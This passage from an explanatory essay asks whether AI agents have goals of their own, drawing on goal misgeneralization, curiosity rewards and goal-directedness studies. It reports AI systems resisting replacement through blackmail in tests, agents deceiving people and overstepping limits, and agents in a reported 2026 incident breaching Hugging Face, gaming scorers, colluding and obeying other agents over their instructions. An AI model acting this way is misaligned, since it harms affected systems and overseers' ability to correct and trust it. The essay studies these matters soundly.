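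Varying the training levels largely fixes the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of them made the agents much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, repeated the experiment and found that if the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of a training level, the agent learned to find it wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, describes an agent that learned to go for the coin through further training on levels where the coin had moved, with no reward information from those levels. But these researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. With a larger system, someone would first have to notice which features of the training had always occurred together.

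Shah and colleagues found a similar mistake in Gopher, a language model from DeepMind. They gave it ten worked examples of calculations with two unknown values, in which it had to ask for the values before answering. When they then gave it a sum with no unknowns, it still asked a needless question, such as what 6 was. It had learned from the examples to ask questions as well as to calculate, though this goal came from the prompt and lasted only as long as the prompt. Later models trained on programming tasks sometimes learned to write the answers a test expected into the program instead of solving the problem. In that case the reward was at fault, because both approaches passed the tests and earned it.

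Training can produce a goal that persists, at least in the kind of world the agent trained in, but it is less reliable at producing the goal its makers intended.

### Rewarding curiosity

Rewards for tasks also teach a machine nothing if it never stumbles on the task. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, contrast this with a three-year-old on a playground, who keeps busy although college, a job and a house are much too far away to reward anything she does. They gave their agents a reward for being surprised:

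*r*ₜ = (η / 2) ‖φ̂(*s*ₜ₊₁) − φ(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖²

φ(*s*ₜ₊₁) is a list of numbers that describes what the agent finds after it acts, φ̂(*s*ₜ₊₁) is what it had predicted, and η sets the scale. The further the prediction is from what happens, the larger the reward.

Suppose that η is 1, so the reward is half the square of the agent's prediction error, and that a single number describes how far a door is open. The agent pushes the door, expecting 0, and finds 4, which earns it a reward of 8. Next time it expects 3 and earns 0.5, and soon the door earns it almost nothing. Suppose the room also has a television showing static, described by a number that is 0 or 4 at random. The best prediction is 2, which is always wrong by 2, so the agent earns 2 at every step it watches. By the fifth step it has earned more from the television than it ever will from the door, so it maximizes its reward by continuing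 to watch.

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this problem appeared almost as soon as the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding prediction errors in 1991. Pathak and colleagues tried to avoid it by changing what the agent predicts. They trained a second network to identify each action the agent took from what the agent saw before and after it. Static and leaves moving in a breeze don't help with this task, because the agent's actions don't affect them. The network's description of the world therefore tends to leave them out, and the agent stops earning a reward for watching them.

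In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, most of them Atari games, with curiosity as the only reward. Agents using Pathak's method scored better than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although their training never used the score. In a two-player version of Pong with curiosity on both sides, the rallies got so long that they broke the game's software.

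The agents also learned to avoid dying, even though Burda and colleagues had removed every signal that a game was over. Dying sent an agent back to the start, which it had seen many times and could easily predict, so it earned little curiosity reward there. This is a small, real case of self-preservation as a means to something else.

Then Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel. Because the agent's actions now affected the picture, Pathak's method no longer filtered it out. In the same maze without a television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time, while agents rewarded only for reaching it never found it. The television drastically slowed the curious agents' learning, though some eventually learned to reach the goal.

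Schmidhuber's own remedy was to reward the agent for getting better at predicting. The agent would then get a reward of 7.5 from the door when its prediction error falls from 8 to 0.5, and nothing from the static. But improvement is hard to measure, and in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no practical way to do it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) offers a method but still describes the general problem as open.

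*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows that several rewards meant to encourage exploration can lead an agent to pass up information about its world. In one example, an agent starts a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. The agent can ask whether the alarm will ever ring, after which the machine's display goes dark for good, or it can skip the question and keep a display that shows random colours when it presses buttons. If the reward is surprise, measured in bits, both choices give 2 bits at the start. After that, the live display adds another bit each time it changes and the dark one adds nothing, so the best policy is never to ask. The paper proves that rewards for seeing rare things, or for having influence over what one sees, can lead to the same choice. A reward for the total information gained about the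 world avoids this mistake, at least when the number of possible worlds is finite.

A formula for curiosity can make a machine seek things out without being given a task, but it seeks whatever the formula measures. When the formula works properly, the machine also loses interest in each thing as it learns about it, so curiosity doesn't give it a lasting attachment to anything.

### Agents that set their own goals

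Researchers call agents that choose their own goals and then pursue them "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end". A survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), defines them as agents that generate both their goals and the signals they learn from. Such an agent might decide to reach the far corner of a room, score each attempt by how close it gets, and choose a new goal once it can get there.

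It needs some rule for picking. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes that it should choose goals that will turn out better than it expects:

U(*s*) = V(*s*) − V̂(*s*)

V is the reward, counted over time, that the agent would actually get by pursuing a goal from situation *s*, and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of V. The goal's appeal is the difference between the two. If getting out of a maze is worth 10 but the agent expects only 4, the appeal is 6. Once the agent knows the way, it expects 10 and the appeal falls to 0, so the agent moves on.

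An agent that sets its own rewards could also cheat by giving every situation a high reward and doing nothing. Gershman's rule discourages this because the agent would come to expect high rewards, and then no situation would be better than expected. The rule is not yet a practical algorithm, and he leaves open how well it would work with a very large number of possible goals.

Gershman's agent has goals of its own for a while, but it keeps only the rule behind them, which a programmer wrote. People can hold on to a goal for longer. One of Gershman's examples of arbitrary human goals is that of Bruce Masters, who by 2014 held the record for visiting the most pubs, at 46,495. He kept going even though the last few thousand presumably held few surprises for him.

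Other recent projects also leave part of the problem to people. *HERAKLES* (2025) focuses on helping an agent learn increasingly hard goals, and assumes that another mechanism has already supplied the goals and their rewards. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), a language-model agent sets its own tasks, but the paper acknowledges that the agent's system prompt or software always limits its choice, even if the instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact".

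*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. On each of 144 turns, the player chose one of six potions and guessed its recipe, which had two or four ingredients. Nobody paid the players for learning recipes or told them that a test would follow. The people explored gradually, each in their own way. Most of the models either found one working recipe and kept using it or did surprisingly badly, and repeated runs of the same model differed little. Asking the models to reason step by step helped only slightly. Repeating a success is a sensible way to score well, but it suggests little interest in the other potions.

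An MIT experiment with a newer model had livelier results. In *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026), thirteen coding agents running Claude Opus 4.7 spent thirty hours with no task on a simulated island that held twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. They built towers, climbed hills and tried out the island's physics. One accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial to it. Another drew a new figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, checking a list of its earlier ones to avoid repeats. A third decided that its juggling record had broken its own rules, so it cancelled the record and started again.

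Each agent lost its memory of the session every hour, so it kept track of these projects in text files it wrote for itself. The projects are the closest this research comes to goals that a machine both invents and keeps. But a file in the main runs described the agent as curious and easily bored, and software prompted it to continue whenever it stopped. Some agents answered several prompts in a row with a single full stop, which the researchers classed as resting. Without the prompts, an agent would have stopped after its first message, so it is hard to tell how much it cares about its projects.

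### Building drives in

LeCun would put the motivation into the design. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a set of slides on LeCun's 2022 position paper of the same name, quotes his aim of machines whose behaviour "is driven by intrinsic objectives" and not by rewards from outside. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) explains how the parts would work together:

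1. A perception module estimates the state of the world from the machine's sensors.
2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states those actions would lead to.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states for discomfort.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the cost, the machine carries out the first action, and the cycle begins again.

A short-term memory keeps track of the states and costs, and a "configurator" adjusts the other modules to suit the task.

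The drives are in the cost module, which has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage, wasted energy or breaking a built-in rule. It is hard-wired, so training can't alter it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Suppose a household robot's intrinsic cost is 2 if it stops work to recharge and 10 if its battery runs out. Continuing to work adds no intrinsic cost at first, but the critic predicts the 10, so the robot goes to its charger.

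Such a machine would have a persistent goal built into it. It would also fit what LeCun had written with Zador about machines serving goals that people set, since people would write the intrinsic cost, though they would have to write it well. A robot whose intrinsic cost rose whenever its camera detected an unhappy face could lower that cost by comforting people, but also by avoiding them. LeCun's paper gives more attention to another part of the design, the world model. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* points out that more than half of the paper's main text is about it.

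The critic is another weak point, because it has to learn. CoinRun's critic also had to predict what lay ahead, and it learned to assign value to a wall. A critic that misjudged a new situation could steer the machine towards damage that a hard-wired cost would register only once it happened. Meta AI's account lists how to train the critic among the questions LeCun had not yet answered.

Since then, engineers have made the most progress on the world model. LeCun's design for it, called a joint embedding predictive architecture or JEPA, predicts an abstract description of what comes next and leaves out unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf. *VJEPA* (2026) traces a series of planning systems back to this idea. For *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers used a model of this kind to control robot arms in two laboratories not included in its robot training data. The arms could reach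 for objects, grasp them and move them. Liu, Huang and colleagues report success rates of 98% and 87% on two standard manipulation tests in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026). *RoboJEPA* (2026) studies how performance improves with larger models and more robot data.

In these systems a person supplies the goal, typically as a picture of the desired result. RoboJEPA's planner tries out many sequences of actions in the model, selects those whose predicted results look most like the picture, carries out the first action and plans again. Changing the picture changes the robot's goal. This is the planner from LeCun's design, but with a goal supplied by a person in place of the hard-wired discomfort that was meant to make the machine want something.

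### Whether anyone has reason to try

Developers have good reason to work on persistence, since customers pay for agents that finish long jobs. They also have good reason to make sure an agent learns the intended goal, since nobody wants one that pursues a different goal. It is harder to see who would pay for a machine that kept goals of its own, because a company gains nothing from a coding agent that has interests outside its work.

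The best practical reason is that agents learn from their hobbies. After the island agents had spent their thirty hours there, Cloos and colleagues gave them set tasks and compared them with newcomers running on the same model. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of the thirteen newcomers. The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Six of the experienced agents had discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it while jumping, which the island's designers hadn't known. Cloos and colleagues suggest that agents could have a period of play, like a childhood, before they start work.

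But this benefit comes from inventing goals, and the agents didn't need to keep those goals. They did the set tasks when given them. Cloos and colleagues warn that self-direction can conflict with following instructions and weaken people's control, and they recommend closed playgrounds with extra monitoring. A developer who took that advice would want the agent to drop its own projects as soon as someone gave it work. Researchers who want to understand life or minds, such as Man and Damasio with their soft robots, probably have the most reason to build a machine that won't drop its projects.

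A machine could still come to keep a goal without anyone intending it to. Nobody set out to make an agent that headed for the right-hand side of a screen. That agent had no representation of its own training, so it couldn't defend its goal, and a few levels with the coin elsewhere were enough to change it. A system that understood its training and could plan could act to keep its goal, even though people had supplied the training. Bostrom had argued that agents would protect their goals, and Turner expected a robot that cared about tidy rooms to do so by leaving the reward button alone. His colleague Quintin Pope added that the robot would probably still want control of the button, to stop anyone from changing its values in ways it didn't endorse.

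Whether that happens depends partly on which goals survive varied training. Language models practise a huge range of tasks, which should remove narrow quirks like running to the right, because some task will eventually penalise them. But variety won't remove a tendency that helps on every task. Turner noted in 2022 that if an agent learned both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, each kind of task would strengthen the skills it required, but both might strengthen thoughts about reward. Varied training could also strengthen a determination to finish the job.

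## Whether today's AI models have goals of their own

When a coding agent works all night on a difficult bug, it may be pursuing its user's goal. It may also be imitating people, since its training text includes many programmers who refused to give up. Or it may have an interest of its own that the work happens to serve. Its behavior would look the same in each case, so researchers need situations in which these explanations predict different behavior.

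If the goal came from the user, the agent should drop it when the user replaces it. If the agent is imitating people, its behaviour should depend on how closely the situation resembles something people write about, so a change of wording or setting could make a large difference. If the interest is the agent's own, it should persist through both kinds of change, and the agent should give up other things for it, as a dog leaves a warm bed when it smells food.

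### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

On one long-standing view, we have good reason to say that something has a goal if doing so helps us predict its behavior. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance". A chess player takes this stance when they think of a chess engine as wanting to protect its queen. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) stress that the stance is a practical strategy and doesn't commit anyone to a view about what the engine is really like.

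Some philosophers go further and hold that having a goal is nothing more than being predictable in this way. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman used this approach in 2025 when they asked which desires would make the best sense of ChatGPT's behavior. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for internal representations as well as dispositions to act.

If a system has a goal whenever we can predict its behavior by assuming it has one, then a chess engine has a goal, and so does Codex while it is working under a user's standing goal. By that standard, we can easily say that today's models have goals, but we still don't know whose goals they are.

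*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for what a system is aiming at. If the system acts to bring about an outcome, it should act differently when that outcome will happen anyway. A user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. The model told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, the model advised chewing the aspirin, unless they were allergic. Its first answer was apparently meant to get the user help.

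In another test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana" once. It hinted at a long yellow fruit, kept steering the conversation that way if the user said "apple", and stopped once the user had said the word. This goal came from its instructions and was very temporary. The aspirin advice probably reflects a more lasting goal, because developers train models to be helpful whatever the prompt, but people chose that goal too.

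### Objections to measuring goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goals objectively. They criticise, among other things, a 2024 definition under which a system is goal-directed towards an outcome to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is trying to get that outcome. The standard example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not want cheese.

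If the maze contains no cheese, all routes are equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random behaves exactly like one doing its best. The same is true if every route leads into a black hole. Rajcic and Søgaard think better definitions can deal with such cases, but they consider it harder to say exactly what the goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might know only that it is looking for something yellow.

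Adding a second mouse that also wants the cheese makes the calculation harder. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects from it. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model of decision-making fits the system. They prefer to observe agents in realistic simulations, without assuming that an internal goal causes their behavior.

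It is hard to identify a machine's exact goal. The CoinRun agents seemed to be after the coin until the experimenters moved it. An experimenter who can think of two possible goals can often tell them apart with a similar test. Nobody can test for every possible goal, but many purposes don't require it. People who need to correct a machine have to know whether it will resist, but they can leave some finer questions about its aims open.

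Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to read goals directly from networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. That program did no better than chance. The result is a good reason not to expect to find a goal written in the parameters, but it is weaker evidence about what researchers could learn by watching a network's internal activity while it works.

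### How fully models use their abilities

A model that fails at a task may have lacked the ability or may not have used it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two with this formula:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀)

GD is the model's goal-directedness and R is its average score on the task. R₀ is the average score from choosing actions at random, and R\* is the best average score that a system with the model's abilities could get.

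If random play scores 12, and a model scores 16.5 but could score 18 by fully using its abilities, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 12) / (18 − 12) = 0.75. A weaker model that scores 15, the most it could, has a goal-directedness of 1 because it fully uses its abilities, even though it does the job less well.

Finding R\* is the hard part, so Everitt and colleagues used tasks that they could break into pieces. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. They first asked the model only to estimate one block's height, and recorded how far off it was. They then calculated how tall a tower it would build if it estimated every block that well.

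In another task, the model had to stack the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and the model was sometimes interrupted with an excerpt from Wikipedia. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, with three to five blocks and 30 runs for each setting.

Most models fell short of a full score, especially on tasks that required measuring. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger job than when it was the whole job. This matters because repeating a measurement reduces error only slowly. Averaging four readings halves the typical error of a single reading, and cutting it to a fifth takes 25 readings.

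In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three readings were above 10 cm, although no block was taller than that. The model wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took none and built towers of unequal height.

Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" raised its score a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered the score. Even with encouragement, the model scored well below what its abilities allowed. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, so the score seems to reflect a fairly general tendency.

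Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025 on models that are now old, and left out reasoning models because these kept inventing the results of their own actions. Newer agents may therefore score very differently. The researchers measured only how hard models pursue a goal given in the prompt, and found that models often pursued it without full effort. A low score doesn't show that a model would rather be doing something else. The researchers suggest that training may have taught models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. If so, a goal that people trained into the models was interfering with one that people gave them in the prompt.

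### The useless key

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behaviour and the internal workings of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model whose parameters OpenAI has published. The model received a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal. Its moves got worse on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task itself rather than to an accidental feature of the layout.

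When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and got there in every run. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Three quarters of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In another test, two equally short paths led to the goal, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key in 67% of runs.

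The researchers suspect the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its detours to get keys imitate human text and get in the way of the goal it was given, but they don't show that the model has an interest in keys. An experimenter could test for such an interest by renaming the key or making the detour much longer, and seeing whether the model still went for the key.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from GPT-OSS's internal activity. The best probes labelled about 70% to 76% of squares correctly and, on average, placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map the probe recovered. Those moves may reflect a poor internal picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

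The probes could also recover the model's plans. After the model had finished reasoning, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning seemed to make the model's representation of its next move clearer, but its representations of the map and its longer plan less clear.

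This is better evidence of a goal than behaviour alone, because the model's activity contains information about the goal's position and a route to it. It doesn't yet show that the model *uses* this information. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity to indicate a different position for the model or the goal, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once.

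The goal they found was also in the prompt they had written. They could train a probe to find it because they knew where it was on every grid. To look for a model's own interests this way, researchers would first need some idea of what those interests were, and examples with and without them.

### Whether a model's mistakes point the same way

A model with a hidden goal should make mistakes that lean in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test for this by giving a model the same question many times and splitting its error into two parts:

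error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. If the right answer is 100, a model that always says 90 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same squared error, but all of it comes from variance because the average answer is right. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

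They adapted this measure to multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Newer models have overtaken all of them.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about equally accurate. Yet most of the models became slightly more consistent when given a larger budget for reasoning. Perhaps when an attempt runs unusually long, the model's reasoning has often gone off track.

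Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a simplified experiment, the researchers trained networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

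When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer on nearly every try. A system with a settled interest in staying on might give more consistent answers, unless it was trying to hide that interest. The variation is easier to explain as imitation, because people have written many different things about machines being switched off.

Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI's failures on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for the kinds of mistakes they measured, but there are several reasons not to extend that conclusion to long-term aims.

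Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. If bias contributes 60 units of error and variance 40, error-incoherence is 40%. If a better model cuts these to 5 and 15, error-incoherence rises to 75%, even though variance has fallen by more than half. A model's answers can also vary while its aim stays the same, just as a taxi driver can take a different route to the airport every day.

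The method also requires a known right answer, which exam questions and software tests have. Nobody knows in advance what a model's hidden goal would be, so nobody can measure how consistently the model pursues it. And the tasks gave a model little reason to reveal such a goal, since a machine that wanted more computing power would gain nothing by getting a chemistry question wrong.

Hägele and colleagues name another way a model could come to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If developers reward the wrong thing, better training will make the model pursue it more accurately. The error from variance would shrink, but the error from the badly chosen reward would remain. They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. An agent usually can't average its actions in the world, but it can correct its mistakes. That ability matters as much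 here as it did for LeCun's formula.

### Preferences when nobody sets a task

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for more lasting preferences by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They then tried to explain the choices by assigning each outcome a utility, which works only if the choices are reasonably consistent. Random choices would be circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) for a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. They found that larger models' choices fitted a single set of utilities better, and concluded that value systems emerge as models grow.

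Critics reply that these preferences are unstable. Freire and colleagues note that the values models express can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Both findings could be true, since a model might answer hundreds of questions consistently in one format and give a different, equally consistent set of answers in another. Its preferences would then depend on the format, unlike a dog's preference for meat over lettuce, which stays the same when the bowls are swapped.

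Even stable answers could come from imitation, just as an actor can express Hamlet's preferences every night without sharing them. A model that always answered as a thoughtful, cautious person would answer consistently, because such people tend to hold consistent opinions. Freire and colleagues discuss the suggestion that we treat a model's conversation as role play, in which statements about wanting something belong to the character.

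A model can also say it prefers an outcome without giving anything up for it. A more revealing test would be whether the model spent effort on the outcomes it claimed to prefer, or did worse at a set task to get them. If it did so under many different instructions, and for outcomes nobody had trained it to favour, the case that it has an interest of its own would be much stronger.

Another approach is to leave a model alone and see what it does. The experiment with agents on a simulated island came close to this, but the agents' instructions and repeated prompts encouraged them to keep busy. The agents that replied with only a full stop may therefore be more informative than the ones that built towers.

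### Tests of self-preservation

Researchers have put models in invented situations where someone plans to shut down, replace or retrain them. Some models have resisted, including an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail. The simplest explanation is that these models protect themselves as a means of achieving a goal they were given.

The aspirin test suggests a way to check whether a model resists replacement only so that its task will get done. If so, it should stop resisting when it learns that its replacement will do the task. Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025, telling models that the new system would share their goal, and some still chose blackmail. This is evidence against the idea that they resist only to get the task done, though the models may not have believed what they were told.

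Imitation could still explain the behavior. Tests of this kind often give the model a secret, a threat and very little time, as in a thriller. A model that had learned how such stories go might continue one without having anything at stake itself. An interest in continuing to run should also show up when nothing in the prompt suggests a drama and protecting itself would make the model worse at its work.

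*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers were too ready to see human abilities in the animals and relied too much on striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the AI research, along with a lack of clear theory about what the experiments are testing. The comparison is a good reason to ask for control conditions and to count how often a behaviour occurs. It doesn't show that the behaviour is harmless, because blackmail can hurt people even when the model is only imitating.

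Rajcic and Søgaard also warn about experiments in which people read a model's written reasoning for signs of hidden goals. Readers may interpret the same text differently, and the experiment's invented situation may be unlike anything the model will meet in use. A passage about survival could be a cause of the model's behaviour or only more text in the same style.

Evidence from ordinary work avoids some of these problems. In a progress report for June 2026, METR (2026) put little weight on artificial demonstrations and looked at how agents behaved on difficult tasks. It found that the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish a task or seem to have finished it. But it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

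Those findings fit the hard pursuit of an assigned goal better than they fit an interest in survival. They also differ considerably from the behavior of early 2025 models, which did not measure a block twice. The absence of power-seeking is weaker evidence, because an agent that worked for a few hours on one task had little chance to gain lasting power, and a capable agent might have concealed the attempt.

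METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had considered what agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could do if they tried. It asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it very hard to remove. It expected that to become substantially easier for agents in the following months. (The companies could withdraw from the exercise without any public notice, and could have their private information removed.)

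In such an assessment, a "motive" can come from the agent's task as well as from an interest of its own. An agent could start extra copies of itself because they would help it finish a job, and finding the copies would be much the same problem whichever motive it had. The difference would matter more afterwards, when people tried to remove the motive. If it came from the task, changing the task or the training that made the agent so persistent could remove it. An interest that the agent carried from one task to the next might survive a change of task, and would give the agent a reason to resist retraining.

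### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking skills. Each agent had to find a hidden answer by exploiting a piece of software. OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and a Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune (2026) said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some agents drifted from their own tasks to gathering access and information for a group they called a "collective", while others refused to take part.

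METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' work, mostly from 7 to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. Their most common stated reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. Many already had the answer but wrongly believed the scorer would reject it because they had cheated.

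The agents were mostly pursuing a goal they had been given, or more exactly the score that stood in for it, very hard. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. A person might have concluded that such a task was impossible and stopped. Some agents noticed that they might be exceeding their task and carried on anyway, which is hard to reconcile with Archer and Suhendra's view that models only extend a plot.

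The agents' work for the collective is harder to classify, because no person had set it as a goal. It began as a means to solving the tasks and, for some agents, seems to have become an aim in itself, at least for a while. But the agents picked up this aim from one another's messages. One agent held back from an action it recognised as unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. An agent that changes its aims so easily does not seem to have a firm interest of its own, though it could still be dangerous to anyone in its way.

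A tendency to chase scores is more likely to last, because training could carry it from one task to the next. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. This resembles the reward-seeking that Turner had thought unlikely to emerge from ordinary training. It is difficult to tell from these records whether the score matters to the model or the model has only learned a habit of looking for ways around the rules.

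OpenAI later built a test of how often a model would compromise computer systems while attempting the same kind of task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and system prompt. The model's parameters were unchanged, which suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on the instructions and software around the model. Changing those should have had less effect if the model had been pursuing an interest of its own. Even with a hundredfold reduction, though, about seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack would still have taken part.

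## Whether capable AI can be kept as a tool

OpenAI's models were far less likely to break into other systems when they ran with different software and instructions. A stricter precaution would be to limit a model to giving advice. Holden Karnofsky proposed this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute).

He compared two sets of instructions, which *Tools versus agents* restates. Both begin by calculating which action would raise some quantity the most. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool describes it to a person, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Suppose someone asks for a way to prevent human suffering, and the machine comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. An agent might kill everybody, but a tool would show both plans to a person, who would presumably reject that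 one.

Karnofsky's example, quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. Nothing in its design would lead it to trick a driver into taking its route, because it does not count the driver's obedience as a success. He thought programmers could separate calculation from action in nearly all modern software, and that people should picture advanced AI this way by default.

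### Advice that nobody can check

Yudkowsky argued in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a tool sounds safe only while people describe it in English. A programmer has to turn "explain the plan to the user" into something a computer can calculate, such as choosing the explanation that brings the user's beliefs closest to the truth, which means the machine chooses its words for their effect on a person.

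One of his readers showed how this could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the treatment cost nothing and the prediction was accurate. Scoring the machine on the patient's outcome instead of on accuracy would reward false answers whenever they led to a better result.

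These failures happen only if a machine chooses its answers based on what people will do after reading them. A route finder doesn't do that. A language model comes closer if developers train it on users' ratings, because the training makes it more likely to give the kinds of answers people liked, including flattering or false ones.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could judge the advice. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason may be a search through billions of positions. If a machine proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm just by looking that the protein will fold as predicted. The person still decides, but largely on trust. This matters less when the advice can be tested. A laboratory can test a protein, and a simple program can check a formal proof no matter who wrote it, but there is no such test for advice on how to win a war.

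Finally, he disputed the idea that most software gives advice. Computers rearrange their memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without anyone's approval. People tend to overlook the programs that do this because they never have to deal with them.

### Gwern's case that agents will win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay he first published in 2016, the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose to agents even if they were safer. His first argument is economic. When a machine speeds up part of a job, the person who approves its work becomes the bottleneck. If that person accounts for a fraction *h* of the original time, and the machine makes everything else *k* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

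S = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *k*)

Suppose a job takes ten hours, including one hour for a manager to check the work. If a machine does the other nine hours of work a hundred times faster, that part takes 5.4 minutes and the whole job takes just over 65 minutes, most of it spent on the check. Even a faster machine could not make the whole job more than ten times as fast as it was originally, but dropping the check would make it about 111 times as fast.

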